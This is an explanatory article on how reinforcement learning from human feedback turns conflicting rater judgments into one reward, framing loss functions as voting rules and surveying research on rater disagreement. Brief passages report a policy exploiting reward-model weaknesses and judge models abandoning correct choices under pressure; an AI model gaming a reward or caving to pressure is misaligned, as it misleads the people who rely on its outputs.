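# Aggregating conflicting human value judgments into one reward signal

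## How do many people's judgments become one reward?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but continuing text is different from answering a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example that starts with the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. A model at this stage supplied the right name, then went on to mention a senator from Arizona, a gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. A model with further training gave the name, added the dates of the two terms and stopped.

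Developers call the further training post-training. Some of it uses tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems. Developers rely on people to judge qualities that can't be checked this way, such as tact or how well a response handles a moral question. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge responses, and a second model learns to predict their judgments as a single number, the reward. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that earn a high reward. But people disagree about what a good response is, and no single number can match all of their judgments. Building that number is therefore an act of collective choice, which economists and political theorists study in their work on voting.

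### From comparisons to a reward

People recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can define it, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. RLHF relies on this difference, so raters, the people who supply the judgments, usually read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one.

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote model answers for the language model to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts (a ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons). The last stage used another 31,000 prompts and no human labels, because by then a reward model supplied the scores. Lambert describes the leading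 models of 2026 as products of many rounds of training, with RLHF as one component among several, but the reward model he treats as standard is still of the same type.

Each comparison is recorded as a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of such judgments. The prompt is a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model's response was "Jacob Zuma". The rater preferred another model's response, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source.

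To get from such records to numbers, developers need an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y$ and $y'$ with rewards $r(x,y)$ and $r(x,y')$, it sets the chance that a rater prefers $y$ at

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

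Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to win a comparison. A lead of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between rewards, so adding ten to every reward changes none of them. Because the zero point is therefore arbitrary, Ouyang and colleagues could shift their rewards until the contractors' own answers averaged zero.

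The reward model itself is usually a language model in which a layer that outputs one number replaces the normal final layer. Training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the logistic loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r_\theta(x_i, y_i^{-})\big),$$

where $y_i^{+}$ is the response that the rater preferred in comparison $i$ and $y_i^{-}$ the one that lost. A comparison on which the two rewards are equal adds 0.69 to the sum. If the preferred response leads by 2 the figure falls to 0.13, and if it trails by 2 the figure rises to 2.13, so confident mistakes cost the most.

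Suppose many raters compare the same two responses and 60% pick the first. The loss is smallest when the model also predicts a 60% chance that a rater picks the first, which happens when the first response's reward is higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. For a single pair, the split among raters therefore determines the gap in reward.

### From the reward to the policy

The reward model can now score any response to any prompt, and the last stage uses it to change the language model. Researchers call the language model a policy here, meaning a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

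$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses to prompts from a collection $D$. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the language model before this stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's responses. A response that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference model therefore loses about $2.3\beta$ in reward. The larger the $\beta$ developers choose, the closer the policy stays to the reference model and the less it can change to increase reward.

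In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. They give two reasons for holding the policy back with a penalty. The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those on which the reward model learned. The reward model's scores are unreliable far outside that range, and Liu and colleagues point out that a policy that drifts there can exploit the reward model's weaknesses without any real gain in quality.

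Rewards now come from rubrics and judge models as well as human comparisons. A rubric is a list of written criteria, often weighted, that a person or a model uses to score a response. A judge model is a language model that scores responses in place of a person, often using a rubric. Both reduce the need for human labels, but people still disagree, now about which criteria to use. Constitutional AI, in which a model gives feedback based on a written list of principles, has the same problem. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats the choice of principles as an election with several winners.

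### Why fitting a reward means choosing a rule

The logistic loss ignores who made each comparison. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the method assumes that raters are interchangeable and that their conflicts are noise around a shared truth. This is reasonable for a question about the president of South Africa, because there is a right answer and other raters' labels will tend to correct one person's mistake. On a moral question, a 60-40 split may instead mean that 60% of raters would always choose the first response and the other 40% never would. The fitted reward gap is 0.41 whether the split comes from noise or from consistent disagreement.

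The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that, to save money, they had only one contractor label most comparisons, so the data rarely show where others would have chosen differently. They said the model had absorbed the preferences of the contractors, who were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and also those of the researchers who wrote the instructions and the customers who supplied the prompts. They also doubted that the average labeller's preference is always the right target. When a text mainly affects a minority, that group's judgments might deserve more weight, which would be a different way of counting votes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that when a reward model learns from the pooled labels of an unrepresentative group of contractors, the resulting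 policy optimises an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences.

These terms come from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into collective decisions. A profile is the full list of what every rater prefers. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns a profile into one collective ranking, score or policy. An axiom is a property that such a rule may be required to have. Unanimity, a mild axiom, requires the rule to rank one response above another if every rater does. Condorcet consistency, a stronger one, requires the rule to choose the response that beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority comparison, if there is one.

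Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more alternatives, a rule for combining individual rankings can meet four conditions only if one fixed person's preferences always decide. The rule must work for every possible set of individual rankings, produce a complete ranking without cycles, respect unanimity, and order any two alternatives solely by how individuals order those two. A reward always gives a complete ranking without cycles, so a rule that builds one from raters' rankings must violate one of the other three conditions or let a single rater decide. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) report in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that the last of Arrow's four conditions is usually the one dropped, so the order of two alternatives depends partly on what people think of a third.

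That leaves many rules to choose from, and they can give very different results. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 voters rank three alternatives, and three voting methods each put a different alternative first. The Borda count gives each alternative points according to its place on every ballot. Instant-runoff voting eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places and counts again. Ranked pairs compares alternatives two at a time and, where the majorities contradict one another, drops the narrowest.

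### Three responses to one question

A smaller profile is enough to show the problem in reward training. Suppose raters compare three responses to a prompt asking whether a doctor may help a dying patient end their life. Response A says yes and gives reasons. Response B sets out the arguments on both sides without a verdict. Response C declines to discuss the question. Group 1, with 60% of the raters, ranks A over B over C because its members think the answer is yes and prefer a discussion to a refusal. Group 2, the other 40%, ranks B over C over A because its members want to hear both sides and prefer a refusal to a response they consider wrong.

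| Comparison | Group 1 (60%) prefers | Group 2 (40%) prefers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | B | A wins 60-40 |
| A against C | A | C | A wins 60-40 |
| B against C | B | B | B wins 100-0 |

No three rewards can reproduce these shares through the Bradley-Terry formula. For A to win 60% of comparisons with B and 60% with C, its reward must exceed each of theirs by 0.41. B and C would then have equal rewards, and the formula would predict an even split between them, but every rater prefers B. More data will not help, because the shares are already exact. Some predictions must be wrong, and the form of the loss determines which errors the fit makes. Developers adopted that loss for statistical reasons, but here it also acts as a voting rule, which under ideal conditions ranks responses as the Borda count does.

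Suppose 60% of raters rank response A first and the rest rank it last, while nobody ranks response B last. Different defensible rules for combining these rankings pick different responses, even if no rater has made a mistake.

### Where the comparison with elections breaks down

The link between voting and RLHF became a research programme around 2024. After a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023, Conitzer and colleagues argued that methods from social choice should guide whose feedback developers collect, in what form, and how they combine it. At about the same time, Dai and Fleisig (2024) worked out which parts of the theory carry over to RLHF in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*. A June 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues gathers the results since then, and new ones continue to appear, including those in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026). But *AI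 of the People, by the People, for the People* notes that RLHF pipelines rarely use social choice mechanisms.

An ordinary election has a short, fixed list of candidates, and in the textbook case each voter ranks all of them. In RLHF, the possible prompts and responses are endless, each rater sees only a handful, and the result is a function that must score responses nobody has judged. Dai and Fleisig compare this to an election that has to rate any candidates who might run later as well as the present ones. The function must also generalize from the training prompts to new ones, and from the raters to a wider population. Because the same parameters score every response, fitting conflicting judgments about assisted dying can also shift the scores of responses about abortion or euthanasia for animals.

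Dai and Fleisig split the problem into generalising from judgments and aggregating them, and they find that RLHF research has worked almost entirely on generalising. Familiar social choice axioms need rewording before they apply to RLHF, since they must concern scores instead of winners and distinguish responses that raters saw from those they did not. Some axioms have no clear counterpart. Dai and Fleisig do not accept that Arrow's theorem makes public input hopeless, because which axioms are worth having depends on the decision being made.

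The other difference is that users interact with the policy rather than the reward model, and the step from one to the other can change the outcome a great deal. Halpern and colleagues note that, under ideal conditions, the best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales. If raters compare only A and B, A's reward is 0.41 higher than B's, and the reference model gives the two equally often, then with $\beta = 1$ the policy gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, which matches the raters' split. With the same raters and reward model but $\beta = 0.1$, the odds become 58 to 1, and A appears more than 98% of the time. An aggregation rule can therefore produce a reward with every desired property and still lead to a policy that lacks them.

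## Is the disagreement between raters real, or is it noise?

When 60% of raters prefer one response about assisted dying and 40% prefer another, the split can have at least four sources. Some raters clicked the wrong button or skimmed the text. Some took "may a doctor help?" as a question about the law, others as one about morality. Some had never thought about the subject and picked an answer because the task required one. The rest hold settled, opposing views. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), a paper on labelled language data, makes a similar division and uses the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that two views can't both hold. Both can hold if, for example, one rater answered about the law and the other about morality.

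Averaging is a good remedy for slips. If each of five raters independently gets a comparison wrong 20% of the time, their majority gets it right 94% of the time, and with more raters the figure approaches 100%. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that errors cancel like this only if they are independent and centred on a stable preference. If distressing work pushes many raters in the same direction, the push survives in the average however many labels a developer buys. (They propose this as a hypothesis and have no measurements of its size.)

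When raters disagree because a prompt is ambiguous, the prompt needs rewriting. An answer that a rater made up may deserve no weight. When raters disagree because they hold different settled values, adding more raters only measures the split more precisely. A developer who averages the two groups' ratings is making a moral choice about how much each group should count.

### What raters disagree about

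Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, analyzed disagreement in two datasets. MultiPref has four raters for each of about 10,000 pairs of responses, and HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of 12,000. They called a pair diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

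Zhang and colleagues then read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement, allowing more than one per pair. Length was the most common cause, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Prompts with two valid readings accounted for about a fifth in each. Factual errors and broken outputs, which some raters miss or forgive, accounted for 14% and 24%. Disagreement over refusing a request on safety grounds appeared in 16% of the MultiPref cases and none of the HelpSteer2 ones. They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste, not mistakes. That seems right, but little of this taste is moral. However, they inferred the causes from the texts without asking the raters, and their coders agreed only moderately with one another.

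Reward models trained on such data predicted about as strong a preference for one response when raters diverged as when they agreed. On MultiPref pairs that most raters called a tie, an existing model named Skywork still gave the higher-scoring response a 76% chance of winning, on average.

The largest source on disagreement about values is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), for which 1,500 people from 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The instructions encouraged them to raise subjects that mattered to them or divided their community. They scored responses on a slider from 1 to 100, and each score is linked to a survey of the rater's background and beliefs. In the United States sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a rater's favourite among the four shown. One model ranked seven places higher among raters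 in Africa than overall, and another ranked seven places lower among raters in Asia.

Some of the disagreement is chance, because random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings. Some comes from people choosing different topics. But Kirk and colleagues found groups of raters who had asked practically the same thing, such as whether God exists, and still had different preferences.

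In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) removed differences in topic by having 100 people rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100, with extra weight on borderline cases. Raters who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower scores, and those with more experience of online abuse gave higher ones. Yet these and other traits explained only 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% once the model included combinations of traits, while features of the prompts explained 27.3%. Li and colleagues note that the design limits what traits can explain, since most of the variation lies between prompts. The remaining variation is a mixture of personal values and noise, which can't be separated because each person rated each prompt only once.

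### Answers without an opinion behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether raters' answers reflect real preferences before deciding how to combine them. They cite Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, were only weakly related on several issues. He called answers with no opinion behind them non-attitudes. Later experiments showed people constructing preferences on the spot, for instance by choosing differently when a 90% survival rate was described as a 10% mortality rate. Ghafouri and colleagues expect such answers to be most common on unfamiliar moral questions. If they are right, the problem also affects methods designed to respect disagreement, such as models that predict the spread of scores, because those methods would preserve these answers as if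 they were real opinions.

One objection is that meaningless answers only add noise. Suppose half the raters have an opinion and 80% of those prefer response A, while the other half guess. A then wins 65% of comparisons instead of 80%, and its fitted lead in reward falls from 1.39 to 0.62. The guessing weakens the signal but doesn't change the winner. To answer this objection, Ghafouri and colleagues need to show that inconsistency pushes judgments in a particular direction, and they looked for evidence in PRISM and PluriHarms.

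In PRISM, researchers found 44 cases where one person scored the same response from the same model more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points. One rater gave a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as mistakes in doing the task and one as a real but unsettled view.

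These cases show that raters can be unstable but not how often, because they were selected for large differences. Ghafouri and colleagues found that 136 of 683 pairs of near-identical items (20%) received scores at least 15 points apart. But the responses were identical in only 65 of those 136 pairs, and a rater who scores two different responses differently hasn't contradicted themselves. Their test of wording is cleaner but small, with only three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that they judged equivalent. On those pairs, 71% of raters' paired scores were within 15 points of each other and 17% differed by more than 30. One rater scored two requests for help overriding a reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0.

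In their best-known result, they report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm, with a score of 50 as the dividing line, for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts and moves mean ratings by over 13 points out of 100. The detailed results show smaller effects. In simulations that drew five raters at a time, 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%) changed when only the more consistent half of raters took part, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. The 18.6% seems to add these two counts together, though only the first measures the effect of removing inconsistent raters. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, so dropping the inconsistent half would move the overall mean by only about 6.6. Even so, changing about one verdict in nine matters, and the filter shifts ratings toward greater harm because consistent raters judged prompts more harmful.

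To test how stable preferences are, Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people each compare 20 pairs of responses. For four of the pairs, the next page labelled the response they had rejected as their choice and asked them to justify it. They noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). Psychologists call this choice blindness and had already found it with photographs of faces and with moral opinions.

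The reasons these people gave suggest that they did have preferences. In 34.5% of the swaps, the reasons fitted the response they had originally picked, while in 21% they fitted the substitute and in 35.5% they were too vague to match with either. Failing to notice a swap also differs from choosing differently a second time, which Wu did not test. The page showed only one response, so people had nothing to compare it against.

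Wu also measured how much unstable labels would harm reward models by training them on data with some labels deliberately reversed. Reversing 10% at random lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points in the smaller of two models, a drop few developers would notice. Reversing the closest 30% of comparisons nearly eliminated the reward signal, while reversing the clearest 30% left most of it intact. This makes it less likely that noise will average out, because people are probably least stable on close comparisons.

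Judge models may not solve the problem. When Wu calmly told 15 language models that they had chosen the response they had actually rejected, nine of them almost always objected. But when Wu stated their choice correctly and pressed them to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice 91% of the time.

### Who gets filtered out?

If some answers carry no information, the natural step is to remove the people who give them. But how one measures inconsistency decides who goes. For the harm verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues did not use repeated questions. They sorted prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy and calculated, for each rater $a$ and theme $t$,

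$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s scores within theme } t}{\text{expected variance of equally many of } a\text{'s scores drawn at random}}.$$

However, PluriHarms deliberately mixes mild and dangerous prompts on the same theme. A rater who gives 10 to a question about the warning signs of self-harm and 90 to a request for methods therefore has high variance within the theme, while a rater who gives 90 to anything that mentions self-harm has none. The second rater counts as more consistent and is also stricter, which could explain part of the correlation (−0.65) between inconsistency and average harm score. If so, the filter favours raters who condemn whole topics over those who distinguish between prompts, and a policy trained on the remaining labels would probably refuse more requests.

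Filtering out inconsistent raters could also exclude people with less education. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this and found that neither education nor any other trait they measured was a useful predictor of inconsistency. They did not measure fluency in English, which might still predict it. Differences between themes accounted for over four times as much of the variance in inconsistency as differences between raters. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) likewise reports that hard items produce unstable answers. When two raters scored 250 texts a second time, they changed their scores most on the texts where they had first disagreed most. Some of that change is statistical, since extreme differences tend to shrink on a second measurement. But if instability comes mostly from the question, removing raters is the wrong way to address it.

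Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three filters on two datasets whose creators had already identified careless or dishonest raters by other means. The filters often removed honest raters who disagreed with the majority. Once they excluded more than about 5% of raters, the average labels drifted away from those of the honest group. Ghafouri and colleagues' comparison excludes half, but their filter is based on the consistency of each rater's own scores, so it doesn't directly penalize dissent. However, Fleisig and colleagues also found that the spammers who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, which would let them pass any test of consistency.

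Ghafouri and colleagues are right that a developer can't interpret a split between raters without knowing how stable their answers are. But filtering out inconsistent raters is already a way of aggregating, since it gives them no weight, so it isn't a neutral preliminary step. Ghafouri and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting by consistency produces better reward models.

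### Telling noise from disagreement

Much of the uncertainty comes from how developers collect labels. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proved that anonymous labels from a forced choice between two responses can't reveal why people disagree, however many labels there are. For each rater, let $m$ be the chance of picking the first response minus the chance of picking the second. Let $\mu$ be the average of $m$ across raters, and let $\tau$ be the variance of $m$, which measures stable disagreement. The share of labels for the first response is $(1+\mu)/2$. Since this formula does not include $\tau$, populations with very different amounts of stable disagreement can produce the same 60-40 split.

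| Population | Two different raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, disagrees | Would choose "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the first response 60% of the time | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 60% always pick the first, 40% always the second | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% always pick the first, 80% have no preference and guess | 48% | 40% | 80% |

Pooled labels give only the second column, which is the same in every row. Asking the same people again gives the third column, and the difference between the two disagreement rates is $\tau/2$. Offering a "no preference" option gives the last column.

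Saravanan and colleagues checked their result on simulated data, where a rater's stable view is the only thing linking their two answers. Real people may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make their views look more stable than they are. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget.

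Asking raters the same question again doesn't reveal every problem. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative, while others take it to mean supportive, will answer consistently, and so may someone who deliberately misreports. Written reasons can expose a difference in interpretation. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) asked people to explain their judgments of whether one sentence follows from another. Many disagreed because they were answering different questions about the text, and in about 13% of items people gave the same label for different reasons. In the same kind of task, *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) found that people who reasoned in the same way usually chose the same label. Written reasons may be unreliable, though, because Wu's experiment showed that people can write a fluent defence of a choice they never made.

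Records of who gave each label show whether disagreement follows a pattern. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical model that looks for systematic differences between groups while discounting spam. In simulations, it recovered a minority's answers despite having far fewer labels from them, but its accuracy for that minority fell as spam increased. Pooled data can hide such a pattern. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two equal groups, one choosing an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still matches the overall 50-50 split exactly. They add that demographic labels do not explain why any individual holds a view, so records need to identify individual raters as well as their groups. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that RLHF datasets don't reliably include rater IDs, which are needed to match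 a person's first answer to their second.

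## Which voting rule does standard reward training apply?

Suppose raters hold settled views on the three responses about assisted dying, and a developer knows exactly what share of them prefers each response to each of the others. Fitting a reward to those shares still means weighing one group's preferences against another's. Under ideal conditions, fitting with the logistic loss ranks the responses by Borda score, which is the average share of raters who prefer a response to a randomly drawn alternative.

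In the example, 60% of raters rank A (yes, with reasons) over B (both sides, no verdict) over C (a refusal), while 40% rank B over C over A. A beats both B and C 60-40, so its Borda score (average vote share across pairings) is 0.6. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, for a score of 0.7. C gets 40% against A and 0% against B, for a score of 0.2. The fitted reward therefore puts B first, although 60% of raters prefer A to both B and C.

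### Why the rewards follow Borda scores

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof under two assumptions. The developer knows the true share for every pair, and each response can receive any reward, whatever the others receive. Fix a prompt, and let $D$ be the distribution from which the developer draws responses for comparison. With $P(y \succ z)$ as the share of raters who prefer $y$ to $z$, the loss is

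$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\mathbb{E}_{y,z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big].$$

At the minimum, a tiny change in any one reward leaves the loss unchanged. The derivative of $\log\sigma(t)$ is $1-\sigma(t)$, so differentiating with respect to the reward of $y$ gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r(y)} = D(y)\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) - P(y \succ z)\big].$$

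Setting this to zero yields the first-order condition, in which $r^*$ is the fitted reward:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma(r^*(y)-r^*(z))\big].$$

The average share that the model predicts for a response must equal the average share the response actually gets. Predictions for individual pairs can be wrong, as long as the errors for each response cancel out.

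Let $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}[\sigma(t - r^*(z))]$, the average share that the model would predict for a response with reward $t$. Every term rises with $t$, so $f$ does too. The first-order condition gives $\text{Borda}(y) = f(r^*(y))$, with the same $f$ for every response. One response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

For the three responses, setting A's reward to 0 gives B a reward of about 0.31 and C one of about −1.24.

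| Comparison | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

Every prediction is about 18 points off. The model underestimates A's share against B and overestimates it against C, so A's average is still correct at 60%. Matching the averages makes the model predict the wrong winner between A and B.

The loss has no minimum when, for example, every rater prefers one response to all the others, because raising that response's reward always improves the fit and the reward grows without limit. Adding a small penalty on the squared rewards solves this. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the penalised loss has a single minimum and that, if the developer draws pairs uniformly, the rewards still follow the Borda order.

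Halpern and colleagues trace the first-order condition to Ernst Zermelo's work of 1929. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 and, like Zermelo, assumed that the shares really do come from a Bradley-Terry model. Anderson and colleagues stated the link with Borda in nearly its present form in 2009. Siththaranjan and colleagues then generalized it and restated it for RLHF. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the criterion the rater was using. For instance, Anthropic's early training data mixed comparisons based on helpfulness with others based on harmlessness. A reward model fitted to that mixture takes a Borda count across the two criteria as well as across people.

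### The other responses in the data affect the result

A Borda score is an average over the responses that the developer chooses to compare. Suppose A and B are equally common in the data and C is rarer. A has the higher score if C makes up less than 20% of the sampled responses, and B does if C makes up more. The winner between A and B therefore depends on how often C appears, even though no rater ranks C first or changes their mind about A and B. This violates Arrow's condition that a third alternative must not affect the order of two others.

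In RLHF, a language model usually writes the responses being compared, so its habits affect the result of the vote. If the model often refuses moral questions, many comparisons will include a refusal, and the responses that beat refusals most reliably will score higher.

### Is Borda a good rule?

Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over deep support. Response B is broadly acceptable, since every rater ranks it first or second, while 40% rank A last. A developer whose model serves both groups has a reason to prefer the response that nobody ranks last, especially on a question where people's deepest commitments differ.

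Critics usually object that Borda can overrule a majority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with the same structure, in which five people name their favourite colours. Three of them like blue best, but red wins by seven points to six, a result the paper calls counterintuitive. Blue beats every other colour head to head (it is the Condorcet winner), so Borda is not Condorcet consistent.

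Another complaint is blandness, since a response that everyone finds tolerable can beat one that many people love and some hate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this may partly explain why some models feel like "the safe average", an effect that people might otherwise attribute to deliberate safety training. The theorem makes this plausible, but to measure how much the loss contributes, a developer would have to train otherwise identical models with different aggregation rules. In the example, at least, the winning response, B, is bland because it gives no verdict. Whether that is a fault depends on whether a model should take sides on assisted dying, which can't be determined from the theorem.

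Borda can choose a response that a subgroup strongly objects to, although Halpern and colleagues describe its winner as the response that no subgroup strongly objects to. If 80% of raters put a response first among three and 20% put it last, it wins with a score of 0.8, which no other response can reach. Borda also ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its mostly well-off users. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Poorer students lose information they depend on, while the majority gains a little convenience. With only two options, Borda is the same as majority rule, so the example counts equally against both. Borda also gives raters a reason to misreport their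 preferences.

### Majority labels turn Borda into Copeland

Many developers collect several labels for each comparison and keep only the majority label. Halpern and colleagues observe that this treats the size of the split as noise and discards it. This changes the voting rule, though it looks like harmless data cleaning.

After this step, every share is either 100% or 0%. A beats B and C, and B beats C. A response's Borda score on the cleaned data is just the fraction of its majority contests that it wins, so A scores 1, B scores 0.5 and C scores 0. Ranking by the number of contests won is the Copeland rule, named after the mathematician Arthur Copeland. A now gets the highest reward, with the same raters, the same loss and the same reward model that put B first before. (A wins every contest, so this fit needs the penalty on large rewards.)

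Copeland always ranks a Condorcet winner first, which answers the complaint about colours, but it treats a 51-49 split the same as unanimity. The 40% of raters who put A last have no effect on the rewards, and would still have none at 49%. Discarding the minority's labels probably does more good than harm on questions of fact, but on moral questions it removes the only evidence that the minority exists.

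A developer can apply the Copeland rule only by collecting several labels for each comparison, which OpenAI mostly didn't do for InstructGPT. A single label on a question that splits people 60-40 goes against the majority 40% of the time. Across many similar comparisons, single labels reproduce that split rather than the majority verdict, so the fitted reward moves back towards the Borda rule.

### Near-duplicates can change the winner

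Now suppose C is a clumsier rewording of B instead of a refusal. Everyone finds it slightly worse than B, so the rankings with C included are the same as before. When the developer compares only A and B, A wins 60-40. Adding C contributes no new view about assisted dying, but it raises B's score to 0.7 and puts B ahead of A, because B always beats C.

Copies can also hurt the response they resemble. If we return to the original three responses, with C as a refusal, and add three paraphrases of B that raters like exactly as much as B, then B's score falls from 0.7 to 0.58 because raters split evenly between B and each paraphrase. A still wins 60% of its comparisons with each other response, so it now has the highest score.

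Voting theorists call such alternatives clones, and since the 1980s they have studied which rules resist them. Language models produce many clones because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, a model's responses to one prompt tend to cluster around a few answers, each in many wordings. The number of wordings of an answer in the dataset depends on how the developer samples and filters responses, and is weak evidence of what people prefer.

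Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, turned the idea into a requirement for reward learning. Take any set of responses and any tolerance $\delta > 0$. There must be some distance $\varepsilon > 0$ such that, if the developer adds a new response within $\varepsilon$ of an existing one, two things hold:

- the new response and its near-twin receive rewards within $\delta$ of each other;
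- the reward of every response already in the set changes by at most $\delta$.

The definition applies when the data match the true shares in the population, so any change comes from the clone and not from extra information. Procaccia and colleagues proved that the standard fit does not satisfy this definition.

Their remedy gives each response a weight $w(y)$ for how much of the space of possible responses it represents. Imagine every possible response as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. The weight of $y$ is the fraction of that space that lies closer to $y$ than to any other response in the data. The new loss multiplies each comparison by the weights of both responses:

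$$\mathcal{L}_w(r) = -\sum_{y,z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{y} w(y)\,r(y)^2.$$

In one of their illustrations, the space is a square with responses at three corners, weighted 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. They then add a near-copy of the third response, a tenth of a side away. The third response and its copy now have 0.42 between them, and the first two have 0.34 and 0.24, so the copy takes weight mostly from the response it resembles. The fitted rewards follow a weighted Borda score, in which a group of paraphrases counts about as much as a single response. With these weights, adding the three paraphrases no longer stops B from beating A.

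To test the method on real text, Procaccia and colleagues used a language model to write answers to the prompt "Describe Paris" and to simulate three types of rater who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard loss, romance earned the highest average reward in the original data, but art overtook it after they added near-copies. With the weighted loss, the averages hardly changed. The test covers one prompt with simulated raters and was built to contain clones. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show how often clones cause problems in practice.

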